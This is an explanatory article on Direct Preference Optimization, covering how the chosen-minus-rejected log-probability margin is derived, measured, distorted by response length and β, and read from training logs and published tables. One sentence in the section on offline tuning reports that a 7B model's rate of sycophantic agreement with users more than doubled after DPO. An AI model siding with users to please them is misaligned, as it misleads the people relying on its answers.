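# The log-probability margin between chosen and rejected responses as a measure of preference-tuned language models

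## How is a language model tuned on chosen and rejected responses?

A language model is a program that, given a prompt, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It produces a response by drawing tokens from those probabilities one at a time. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train it to imitate good responses to instructions. Many developers then add preference tuning, which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method for this stage, DPO.

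During DPO training, the software logs the margin, which is how much more the model has raised the log-probability of the chosen responses than that of the rejected ones, on average. The margin comes from the DPO loss, which is derived from an assumption about how preferences arise and a formula for the best possible model under that assumption.

### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. In the toy example from *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for Hugging Face's TRL training library, the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is "blue." and the rejected response is "green." Real responses are often hundreds of tokens long, and those from reasoning models run to thousands.

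In the original method, the SFT model generates two responses to each prompt, and human labellers pick the one they prefer. Rafailov and colleagues also used a public Anthropic dataset of 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two model-written responses and a human label for the preferred one. For an experiment on film reviews, they used a sentiment classifier to choose the preferred responses.

Lambert writes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his online textbook, that most popular preference datasets are now synthetic, with a strong model instead of people rating the outputs of other models. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe a typical pipeline in *Apertus 1.5*, the technical report for a Swiss family of open models. They drew responses from 24 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 675 billion parameters. A judge model scored each response from one to five on truthfulness, helpfulness,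 honesty and instruction following. For each prompt, the response with the highest average score became the chosen one and the response with the lowest became the rejected one, which gave 245,898 pairs.

It takes even less work to label responses by which model wrote them, without comparing the texts. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) did this in *Olmo 3* for the reasoning version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They took every chosen response from Qwen3 32B and every rejected response from the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B. "Chosen" in that dataset means only that the stronger model wrote the response, so it is usually, but not always, the better one.

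### The log-probability of a response

Since the model writes one token at a time, the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log π(y|x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and yₜ is the token of y at position t. The policy, π, is the usual name for a language model treated as a probability distribution over responses.

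Suppose a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The probability of the response is their product, 0.1. The natural logarithms of the three probabilities, measured in nats, are −0.69, −0.22 and −1.39, and they add up to −2.30, the logarithm of 0.1. A response of 300 tokens that averages −0.5 nats per token has a log-probability of −150 nats, or a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁵. Because even a response made of fairly likely tokens is extremely improbable as a whole, practitioners compare responses by the difference between their log-probabilities.

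### From preferences to rewards

Preference labels only give an order. To get from an order to something a model can maximise, DPO assumes that every response has a hidden numerical reward r(x,y), and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the gap between their rewards. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

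The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the absolute level of the reward cannot be inferred from preference data. The derivation of the loss depends on this invariance.

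The next ingredient is a statement of what the ideal model should do. Simply maximising reward would be risky, because any estimate of the reward is reliable only for text resembling the text that raters have judged. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from a frozen reference model π_ref, usually the SFT model:

maximise (average reward of the policy's responses) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

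The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over responses that the policy itself produces. It is zero when the policy and the reference model assign the same probabilities, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) explain in *Provably Robust DPO* that as β goes to zero, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward response, and as β grows without limit, the best policy becomes the reference model.

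### The best policy in closed form

This objective has an exact solution, and the argument is short. Fix one prompt x. The quantity to maximise is

Σ_y π(y|x) · [ r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Dividing by −β turns this into a quantity to minimise:

Σ_y π(y|x) · [ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x,y)/β ]

Now multiply each reference probability by exp(r(x,y)/β) and call the total Z(x):

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β )

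Dividing the reweighted probabilities by Z(x) makes them sum to one, so they form a proper distribution, q(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x). In terms of q, the quantity to minimise is

KL(π ‖ q) − log Z(x)

The second term does not involve π at all. The first is never negative, and it reaches zero only when π and q are the same distribution. The optimal policy is therefore q itself:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

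The best policy scales the reference model's probability for each response up or down according to that response's reward. A made-up prompt with only three possible responses shows the effect.

| Response | Reward | Reference model | Optimal policy, β = 1 | Optimal policy, β = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

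Nobody can fill in such a table for a real model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Xu and colleagues give the vocabulary of Apertus 1.0 as 131,072 tokens, which allows about 10⁵¹ different ten-token responses. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), avoids this sum by fitting a separate reward model to the preference data and then training the policy by trial and error to produce high-reward responses.

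### The DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The term β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a pair. It cancels because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards. In the table, with β = 1, the log-ratio is +0.97 for response C and −1.03 for response A. The difference is 2, which equals the gap between their rewards, and calculating it doesn't require Z(x).

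What remains is a formula for the probability of a preference in terms of two language models. Put the model in training, π_θ, in place of the unknown π*, ask for the parameters θ that make the observed preferences most likely, and the result is the DPO loss. With y_w for the chosen response (the winner) and y_l for the rejected one (the loser), the loss on a single pair is

−log σ( β · [ log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ] )

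and training minimises its average over the dataset. Each log-ratio is an implicit reward: it plays the part of the reward although no reward model exists. The difference in square brackets, averaged over pairs, is the margin. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that the substitution costs no generality. Under mild assumptions, every reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry model has this form, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt.

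The loss for each pair is computed from four log-probabilities, one for each response under the model being trained and one for each under the reference model. By default, TRL uses the starting policy as the reference model, so at the first step all log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose that later in training, the chosen response's log-probability is 2 nats higher than under the reference model and the rejected response's is 3 nats lower. With β = 0.1, the input to the sigmoid is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, the implied probability of the recorded preference is 62%, and the loss is 0.47.

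The gradient, the direction in which each training step moves the parameters, raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. This push is multiplied by a weight that is large when the implicit rewards put the pair in the wrong order. With β = 0.1, a pair in the wrong order by 20 nats gets a weight of 0.88 (leaving aside a constant factor of β), a pair with equal implicit rewards gets 0.5, and a pair in the right order by 20 nats gets 0.12. At 50 nats in the right order, the weight is below 0.01, though it never reaches zero. The weighting seems to matter in practice, since the model could degenerate when Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without it.

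Training uses gradient steps to raise the log-probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. The same parameters determine both log-probabilities, so a step that increases the margin does not necessarily make the chosen response more likely.

### Fixed pairs and fresh samples

DPO in this form is offline training on a fixed dataset. The software computes the probabilities of existing responses, and the model generates no new ones during training. Reinforcement learning is on-policy: the current model generates responses, a reward model or an automatic checker scores them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. This takes much more computation, but the feedback applies to the model's own text. Offline pairs may come from other sources. According to *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026), teacher models now frequently produce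 or filter the data. Even pairs from the SFT model become less representative of the policy as training changes it, and Chowdhury and colleagues note that pairs sampled from the optimal policy are hard to obtain. Online DPO is a compromise that keeps the DPO loss but samples new responses from the current policy at every step and has a judge or reward model rank them.

### Where offline preference tuning is still in use

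Recent technical reports on open models show regular use of offline DPO, with online DPO replacing it in some cases. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 with SFT, then offline DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes largely from checks such as matching a known answer or passing a test. They included DPO because further training the SFT model to imitate Qwen3 32B's reasoning made it worse, whereas the same texts became useful when each was paired with a much weaker one. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, DPO raised the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 69.6 to 74.6 and on the LiveCodeBench programming test from 67.8 to 75.1, but lowered the score on the MATH benchmark from 94.4 to 92.4. The version of Olmo 3 without reasoning traces used a broader mixture. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive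 Preference Optimization* (2026) lists 125,000 strong-against-weak pairs, 125,000 pairs with a GPT judge and 10,000 multi-turn pairs in that mixture. It also reports that the 7B model's rate of sycophantic agreement (siding with the user) more than doubled after DPO.

The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through only some of its parameters. The developers reused the Olmo reasoning pairs after their own SFT stage. In their first DPO run, the loss converged, but the model was less accurate on benchmarks than the SFT checkpoint it had started from. The same recipe had not caused this problem in a dense model. After they switched off the two mechanisms that balance load among the experts, DPO improved helpfulness and preserved reasoning.

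Apertus 1.5 uses both offline and online DPO, after reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues trained the 8B model with online DPO alone. On the 70B model this produced short, brittle responses, so they ran a full pass of offline DPO before online DPO. *Ministral 3* (2026), by contrast, reports that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than either SFT or the offline variants. It also reports that online DPO reduced responses that never end, because any response caught in a loop automatically counts as the rejected one. The Ministral models have 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, so model size may explain the difference from Apertus, but the evidence for this is weak because the two teams used different data and settings. Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium was also trained with online DPO, according to the *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026).

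Some developers skip preference pairs at this stage. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained with reinforcement learning directly after SFT, on the grounds that a program can check the answer to every prompt in its training set.

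## What exactly does the margin measure, and when can two margins be compared?

Papers and software use the word "margin" for the average difference between implicit rewards and for two closely related quantities. A model can score well on one of the three and badly on another.

### The margin, the scaled margin and the raw margin

Chowdhury and colleagues define the margin as the average of h over prompts and pairs, where h is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's. It is measured in nats and does not include β. In their definition, the SFT model generates both responses, but in practice people average over whatever preference dataset they have.

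The scaled margin is β times the margin. For a single pair with margin h, the scaled margin βh is the input to the sigmoid in the DPO loss. Hugging Face's TRL library includes β in its implicit rewards, so the figure it logs as "rewards/margins" is a scaled margin.

The raw log-probability margin is log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), with no reference model term. It is positive when the policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one.

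Regrouping the four log-probabilities in h shows how these quantities are related:

h = [ log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) ] − [ log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x) ]

The margin equals the policy's raw margin minus the reference model's raw margin. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) splits the DPO loss in the same way. Because the reference model's part stays fixed during training, the margin measures how far the policy's preference has moved from the reference model's. The reference model itself has a margin of zero, however well or badly it orders the responses.

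### Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy

Reward accuracy is the share of pairs with h above zero, where the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Multiplying the margins by β changes neither accuracy. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice because the text users see comes from the policy, not from its ratio to the reference model. However, they do not recommend it as a measure of a model's quality.

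An average margin can also hide poor reward accuracy. Three pairs with margins of −2, −2 and 40 nats average 12 nats, as do three pairs with margins of 10, 12 and 14 nats, but reward accuracy is 33% for the first set and 100% for the second.

Chen and colleagues prove that the policy ranks a pair correctly if the reference model already does so and the DPO loss on the pair is at most 0.6. This holds because any loss below log 2, or about 0.69, implies a positive h, and adding a positive h to a reference margin that is zero or higher gives a positive raw margin. If the reference model ranks the pair in the wrong order, as real reference models often do, h must be larger than the size of the negative reference margin for the policy to rank the pair correctly.

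### A pair worked in full

Suppose that the reference model prefers the rejected response by 20 nats and that DPO with β = 0.1 has reduced this gap.

| Log-probability (nats) | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen minus rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | −120 | −100 | −20 |
| Policy | −118 | −110 | −8 |
| Policy minus reference | +2 | −10 | 12 |

The margin is 12 nats and the scaled margin is 1.2. The implied probability of the recorded preference is σ(1.2), or 0.77. The loss is 0.26, down from 0.69 at the start of training. The pair counts as correct for reward accuracy.

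The policy's raw margin is still −8, so it gives the rejected response about 3,000 times the probability of the chosen one. Under the reference model the ratio was about 485 million, so training has reduced it greatly without reversing the order. Reversing the order would require a margin relative to the reference model of more than 20 nats, which means a scaled margin above 2 and a loss below 0.13. The gradient weight has already fallen to 0.23 at 12 nats and would keep falling as the margin approached 20.

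Only 2 of the 12 nats come from the chosen response becoming more probable. A policy with log-probabilities of −130 and −122 would have the same margin, raw margin and loss, although both responses would be less probable than under the reference model.

Whether the policy ranks this pair correctly also depends on whether log-probabilities are summed or averaged over tokens. If the chosen response has 80 tokens and the rejected one has 50, the policy's average log-probability per token is −1.48 for the chosen response and −2.20 for the rejected one, so the chosen response ranks higher. It already ranked higher under the reference model, at −1.50 against −2.00. Chen and colleagues report ranking accuracy both ways but warn that the length-averaged version may mean little, since there is no clear way to sample from length-normalised probabilities. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) instead treats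 the average as the quantity that guides generation. For ordinary sampling, Chen and colleagues have the better case, because the summed log-probability determines the chance of producing a response. The average is common in beam search, which has to rank several candidate texts of different lengths.

### Why the same policy can have different margins

A difference in β is the easiest to correct. A margin of 12 nats appears in a log as 1.2 with β = 0.1 and as 0.6 with β = 0.05. Dividing by β recovers the 12 nats, but it does not undo the effect of β on training. The gradient weight depends on βh, so the margin h must be ten times as large with β = 0.01 as with β = 0.1 before the weight falls to the same level. A run with a small β can therefore reach a much larger margin in nats before its updates become small, whether or not its model is better.

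The margin depends just as much on the reference model. The policy in the worked pair has a raw margin of −8. Replacing the reference model with one whose raw margin is −5 lowers the margin from 12 to −3 without changing any of the policy's parameters, and the pair then counts as wrong for reward accuracy.

This also affects training in rounds. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested an iterative DPO that updates the reference model between rounds, which resets the margin to zero each time. If the margin on a set of pairs rises by 12 nats in the first round and by 5 in the second, the final policy has a margin of 17 against the original model, but the second round's log shows only 5.

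When two policies share a reference model and a set of pairs, the reference terms cancel in the subtraction, so the difference between their margins in nats equals the difference between their raw margins. Replacing the reference model shifts both margins by the same amount. This is the cleanest comparison available, and it works even if the policies were trained with different values of β.

Changing the pairs removes this guarantee. A strong model's response usually differs from a weak model's in many ways that a policy can learn, while two samples from the same model may be almost equally good. For one of their experiments, Chowdhury and colleagues kept only pairs whose true rewards differed by more than 0.1, which removes pairs with nearly equal rewards. Wrong labels also lower the margin, because reversing a label changes the sign of h. If a random share ε of the labels is wrong, the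 expected margin of a fixed policy is (1 − 2ε) times its margin on clean labels. A policy with a clean margin of 12 nats has an expected margin of 9.6 nats when 10% of the labels are flipped and 2.4 nats when 40% are.

The training loss affects how a margin should be read, even when β, the reference model and the pairs are the same. Several alternatives to DPO use the same h but push it towards different values. They include SLiC's hinge loss, IPO's squared loss, and conservative DPO, which allows for a share ε of wrong labels.

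| Loss | Formula for one pair | Where the push on the pair ends | With β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | −log σ(βh) | Nowhere | No limit |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − βh) | h = 1/β | 10 nats |
| IPO | (βh − ½)² | h = 1/(2β) | 5 nats |
| Conservative DPO, ε = 0.1 | −0.9 log σ(βh) − 0.1 log σ(−βh) | σ(βh) = 0.9 | 22 nats |

A margin of 5 nats is on target for IPO, whereas DPO would keep increasing it. IPO and conservative DPO both reduce a pair's margin once it exceeds the target. Robust DPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues propose for noisy labels, instead keeps pushing the margin up strongly, even on pairs that the policy already fits. Its gradient weight is DPO's plus ε/(1 − 2ε), so it never falls below 0.125 when ε = 0.1. Ranking an IPO model below a DPO model because its margin is smaller would penalise it for meeting its training objective.

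### How response length gets into the margin

A log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so a small change to every token adds up to more in a longer response. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.02 nats, in both chosen and rejected responses. A chosen response of 300 tokens gains 6 nats and a rejected response of 100 tokens gains 2. The margin is 4 nats, although the policy has learned nothing about which response is better. With β = 0.1, the implied probability of the recorded preference rises from 50% to 60%. If the lengths were swapped, the same change would give a margin of −4 nats.

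Adding δ nats to the log-probability of every token changes the margin by δ times the difference in length, chosen minus rejected, in tokens. Chosen responses are longer on average in common datasets, so a positive δ tends to raise the average margin.

Lu and colleagues argue that this arithmetic distorts training as well as measurement. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model on each of two subsets of 27,000 pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. The chosen response was always longer in one subset and always shorter in the other. The average score on five benchmarks was 49.7 before preference training, 51.0 after training on the long-chosen pairs, and 40.6 after training on the short-chosen pairs. The subsets may differ in more than length, so this gap alone is weak evidence. When the researchers trained on the same short-chosen pairs with a loss that compares equal numbers of tokens,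 the score recovered to 49.7, which is better evidence for their claim.

The direction of the length effect depends partly on where the text comes from. When the policy writes the response, the expected log-ratio at each token is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so the total tends to grow with length. When the reference model writes the response, it is zero or negative, so the total tends to fall with length.

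*LaSeR* (2025) tracked the implicit reward across 32 solutions that the policy, a reasoning model, wrote for one competition mathematics problem. In every solution, the implicit reward rose with the number of tokens, and longer solutions tended to finish with higher totals. Wrong solutions to such problems are usually longer than right ones, so a higher implicit reward is a poor sign of a correct answer.

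*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that length had little or no relation to the implicit reward on responses like those in the training data, but explained 30% to 46% of its variance on responses generated by the trained policy. Length may therefore have a modest effect on the margin for ordinary training pairs and a much larger effect when someone uses implicit rewards to score new text.

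*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) uses a DPO model's implicit rewards to label new preference pairs. It reports that the winning responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones. Adding a length term to the reward, with a coefficient of 0.023, changed the average difference to −21 characters.

Reward accuracy can miss the effect of length on the margin. If a real preference contributes 3 nats to a pair and length contributes another 4, the margin is 7, but the pair counts as correct with or without the extra 4. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes more generally that length can distort the size of rewards without changing their order.

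### Averaging over tokens

The obvious fix is to divide each log-ratio by the number of tokens in its response. In the example with the uniform shift, both responses then have a log-ratio of 0.02 nats per token, so the difference is zero. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, describes a version of DPO that averages log-ratios this way and keeps the reference model. It uses β = 5, far above the 0.05 or 0.1 common with summed log-ratios, because averages are much smaller than sums. In the worked pair, with 80 and 50 tokens, the length-averaged margin is 2/80 + 10/50, or 0.225 nats per token. Multiplying by 5 gives 1.13, close to the scaled margin of 1.2 in ordinary DPO.

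Hugging Face's TRL offers a length-normalised loss called "sigmoid_norm", but the manual defines the logged rewards without dividing by length. By that definition, a run with this loss and β = 5 would log a margin of 60 for the pair in the worked example, while the loss itself would use 1.13.

Meng and colleagues go further in SimPO and drop the reference model as well. The loss on a pair is

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l|x) − γ )

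where |y| is the number of tokens in a response and γ is a target that the difference should exceed. They recommend a β between 2.0 and 2.5 and a γ between 0.5 and 1.5. The difference in this loss is a length-averaged raw margin, so it doesn't start at zero. With β = 2, the worked pair scores 1.0 before any training and 1.45 afterwards. A SimPO margin of 1.45 and a DPO scaled margin of 1.2 are in different units and have different starting points.

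Without a reference model, SimPO trained about 20% faster and used about 10% less memory than a standard DPO implementation. When Meng and colleagues removed length averaging from SimPO, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model produced long, repetitive text, and its length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark fell from 21.5% to 11.9%.

In DPO, the reference model already offsets part of the length effect, so that test doesn't show that DPO needs length averaging too. The correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO without length averaging, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO. DPO's responses were still about as long as full SimPO's or slightly shorter, despite the higher correlation.

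SimPO's main weakness is that its loss has no term to keep the policy near its starting point. Meng and colleagues found only modest drift with a small learning rate and varied data, but they acknowledge that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates. Lu and colleagues saw some signs of such degeneration. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with SimPO on Anthropic's dialogues wrote responses of about 15 tokens on average, such as "Sure!" where the preferred response offered to provide links. On their 13B model, SimPO lowered the score on a school mathematics test from 40.6 to 29.6. On Llama 3 8B, however, SimPO clearly beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2. Some of the failures may come from the settings, because Lu and colleagues kept almost all of them the same across methods, while Meng and colleagues stress that each method needs its own tuning.

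Averaging over tokens has drawbacks even when the margin still includes the reference model. The derivation of DPO equates the gap between two rewards with β times the difference between whole-response log-ratios, and dividing by length breaks that equality. Averaging also makes a single decisive token count for less in a longer response. A token that contributes 6 nats adds 0.2 to the average of a 30-token response and 0.02 to that of a 300-token response.

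Lu and colleagues therefore preferred SamPO, which randomly samples as many tokens from the longer response as the shorter one contains, then sums the log-ratios. In the 300-token and 100-token example, each response contributes 100 tokens and 2 nats, which removes the length effect and keeps the result on the scale of a sum. On the 13B model, SamPO reached a length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 17.6%, compared with 15.0% for DPO and 14.5% for an averaging version rescaled by the mean response length. However, SamPO ignores a random part of every longer response, which may include the tokens that made it better or worse.

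Length normalisation does not always help. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) used the difference in implicit reward to choose training pairs, and dividing by length did not improve the quality of the selected data. Whether to normalise depends on whether chosen and rejected responses differ systematically in length and on how the margin will be used.

### Dividing by spread or uncertainty

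Another way to put margins on a common scale is to divide their average by their standard deviation across pairs. The ratio is 0.6 for the pairs with margins of −2, −2 and 40 nats, and 7.3 for the pairs with margins of 10, 12 and 14, although both sets have the same average. β cancels out of the ratio. But the ratio also falls when some preferences are much stronger than others, so a policy that reflects those differences correctly can score worse than one that gives every pair a similar margin.

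Some training methods also use the spread. β-DPO keeps a running average and standard deviation of h, samples 80% of each batch, favouring pairs close to the average, and adjusts β for that batch. This limits the influence of outliers, but a pair with an unusual margin may be informative rather than mislabelled. Because β changes between batches, scaled margins from two steps of the same run are no longer in the same units.

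Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, assume that preferences are noisier for some prompts than for others, so they divide the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry model by a noise scale q that depends on the prompt. Raising q from 1 to 2 has the same effect on the preference probability as halving the reward gap. Their datasets also record how strongly annotators preferred the chosen response, on a scale from 1 to 3. They use this strength, k, as a threshold that the scaled margin should exceed. They also call this threshold a margin, although it is a target rather than a measurement.

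There are two ways to combine the scaled margin with the strength k and the noise scale q: divide the margin by q and then subtract k, or subtract k first and then divide by q. For the worked pair, with a scaled margin of 1.2, k = 1 and q = 2, dividing first gives 1.2/2 − 1 = −0.4, which is below the threshold of zero. Subtracting first gives (1.2 − 1)/2 = 0.1, which is above it. Dividing first therefore means that noisier prompts need a larger margin. If the subtraction comes first, the required margin stays the same and q only controls how sharply the loss changes around it.

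Estimating q takes most of the training. Khorasani and colleagues split the prompts into five groups and train five auxiliary models, each on four of the groups, then use each model to compute margins for the group it did not train on. A small network learns to predict q from features of the prompt, with its predictions kept between 0.5 and 2, and stays fixed while the final policy trains. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the auxiliary models took 1,133 updates in total, compared with 150 for the final policy. Later variants can reuse the auxiliary models, and the finished model runs without them.

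Response length can also distort this estimate. The researchers prove that two prompts with the same thresholds and the same per-token margins can get different values of q only because one has more variable response lengths. Their strongest method therefore averages log-ratios over tokens and keeps the reference model. They set its β at 18.225, which is 0.05 times the median response length of 364.5 tokens. This matches ordinary DPO with β = 0.05 only when both responses have that length.

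On 800 test prompts, with a reward model as the judge, the method won 65.3% of comparisons against DPO. A version with token averaging and strength thresholds, but with the scale q fixed at 1, won 56.6%. Compared directly, the learned scale beat the fixed one 57.7% of the time (95% interval 54.3% to 61.0%). The learned scale seems to help, although each result comes from a single training seed and the final policies were matched on number of updates, not total computation.

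We cannot conclude from a better policy that q measures uncertainty in human preferences. Doubling every reward gap, every threshold and q leaves the preference probabilities unchanged, so the data can determine q only if the thresholds are known and cannot be absorbed into the rewards. Suppose annotators compare three responses to a prompt and prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. If the strengths of these preferences are 1, 1 and 2, the threshold for A over C is the sum of the other two, just as reward gaps add up, and q remains undetermined. If all three strengths are 1, the thresholds do not add up this way, and exact model scores would determine q.

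Almost no real prompts allow such a check. Of the 22,756 training prompts in the larger dataset, 22,112 have only one distinct pair of responses, and just 12 meet the condition through comparisons between different responses. Khorasani and colleagues therefore say that q may reflect task difficulty, unclear prompts or errors by the auxiliary models as well as annotator disagreement. Two runs with separately fitted scales can thus give different normalised margins for the same policy on the same pairs.

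## Why do practitioners watch the margin, and how do they read it?

TRL reports the scaled margin by default during DPO training. An early version of the Hugging Face manual listed four reward metrics, and the current version lists the same four, along with log-probabilities and several general training statistics. For the pair worked through earlier (β = 0.1, chosen response up 2 nats, rejected response down 10), the main entries would be as follows.

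| Name in the log | What the trainer averages | Worked pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| rewards/chosen | β × log-ratio of the chosen response | 0.2 |
| rewards/rejected | β × log-ratio of the rejected response | −1.0 |
| rewards/margins | The first value minus the second | 1.2 |
| rewards/accuracies | Share of pairs with the higher reward on the chosen response | 1 |
| logps/chosen | Policy's log-probability of the chosen response | −118 |
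| logps/rejected | Policy's log-probability of the rejected response | −110 |

The manual's wording leaves it unclear whether the log-probabilities are sums or per-token averages, but their size usually shows which they are. A per-token average for the chosen response here would be −1.48. If they are sums, subtracting the last row from the one above gives the raw margin of −8, which shows that the policy still assigns a higher probability to the rejected response, although a plot of rewards/margins alone won't show this.

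Chowdhury and colleagues connected this logging habit to theory. They define the margin gap as the optimal policy's margin minus the trained policy's, and describe it as "quite commonly used by practitioners", citing TRL. This is slightly inaccurate, because computing the gap requires the optimal policy, which nobody has. TRL logs only the trained policy's margin. The citation also shows that many people see this number, but not how many rely on it. Their definition assumes the labels are correct, whereas the trainer uses whatever labels the user supplies.

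### Why the number is popular

The trainer already computes all four log-probabilities for the loss, so the margin takes only a few more subtractions at each step. A win rate requires the model to write responses and a judge to compare them, so nobody measures it at every training step. In *Less is More*, for example, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested chat models by generating answers to 805 questions and having GPT-4 judge them.

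The margin also involves no sampling, so scoring the same checkpoint on the same pairs twice gives the same value. It is easy to read in a log because it normally starts at zero, so a positive value means that the policy has moved towards the chosen responses since training began.

Papers also use the margin as evidence. *HPS* (2025) argues that, for a fixed reward on the preferred response, a larger margin means the model is less able to generate the dispreferred ones. That condition matters a great deal because DPO does not hold the preferred response's reward fixed. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, list better implicit reward margins among their method's advantages. Deng and colleagues help explain why their method works by pointing to a training loss that falls quickly and a training margin that rises quickly. These two observations are nearly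 the same, since the DPO loss on a pair decreases as its margin grows.

### Reading a published table line by line

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, used the scaled margin as a main evaluation metric and used no generated text. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with adapters (small sets of added weights) on one kind of preference and then on another. After each stage they scored held-out pairs of both kinds, always with the original model as the reference. These are their results for Anthropic's dialogues, with harmlessness first and helpfulness second.

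| Model | Pairs scored | Scaled margin | Reward accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Either kind | 0 | 50% |
| After harmlessness training | Harmlessness | 0.925 | 67.0% |
| After harmlessness training | Helpfulness | −0.508 | 38.1% |
| After both stages | Harmlessness | 0.707 | 61.4% |
| After both stages | Helpfulness | 0.283 | 57.8% |

The first line is true by construction because the original model is its own reference, which makes every pair a tie. Bhandari and colleagues give ties half credit, so the accuracy is 50%. According to its manual, TRL counts a pair as correct only if the chosen reward is strictly higher, so exact ties would give 0%, and a TRL log that starts with zero accuracy does not necessarily indicate a bug.

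On the second line, training has raised the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one on about two thirds of the harmlessness pairs. This is reward accuracy, so the model itself may not rank two thirds of them correctly.

The third line shows that as the model learned harmlessness, it moved the wrong way on most helpfulness pairs. An ordinary training log would miss this because it covers only the harmlessness pairs used in training. The fourth line shows a milder effect in the other direction, with helpfulness training removing about a quarter of the harmlessness margin.

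The last line depends on which model is the reference, as it does whenever training runs in rounds. The helpfulness margin rose by 0.791 relative to the harmlessness-trained model, which was the reference during the second stage, but by only 0.283 relative to the original model, because most of the second-stage gain reversed damage from the first stage.

Their results on another dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, include a real case of a high average margin with poor accuracy. On the dataset's helpfulness pairs, a model trained only on harmlessness had an average margin of 0.761 and an accuracy of 51.4%. A model trained on helpfulness had a smaller margin, 0.622, but an accuracy of 67.3%. Someone choosing by margin would pick the harmlessness model, even though it had moved the wrong way on almost half the pairs.

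On the harmlessness pairs of the same dataset, the margin rose from 14.1 to 16.9 in the second stage, while accuracy rose from 95.6% to 95.9%. A pair with a scaled margin of 14 already has a DPO loss below one millionth. Increasing it further barely changes the implied preference probability but still counts in full towards the average margin.

### What the curves allow a reader to infer

Most people hope to see rewards/chosen rise and rewards/rejected fall. If they reach 0.2 and −0.6 with β = 0.1, the chosen responses are, as a geometric mean, about 7 times as likely as under the reference model (a gain of 2 nats), and the rejected responses are about 400 times less likely. A reader can conclude that both sides moved in the intended direction on average, but only for responses in the dataset.

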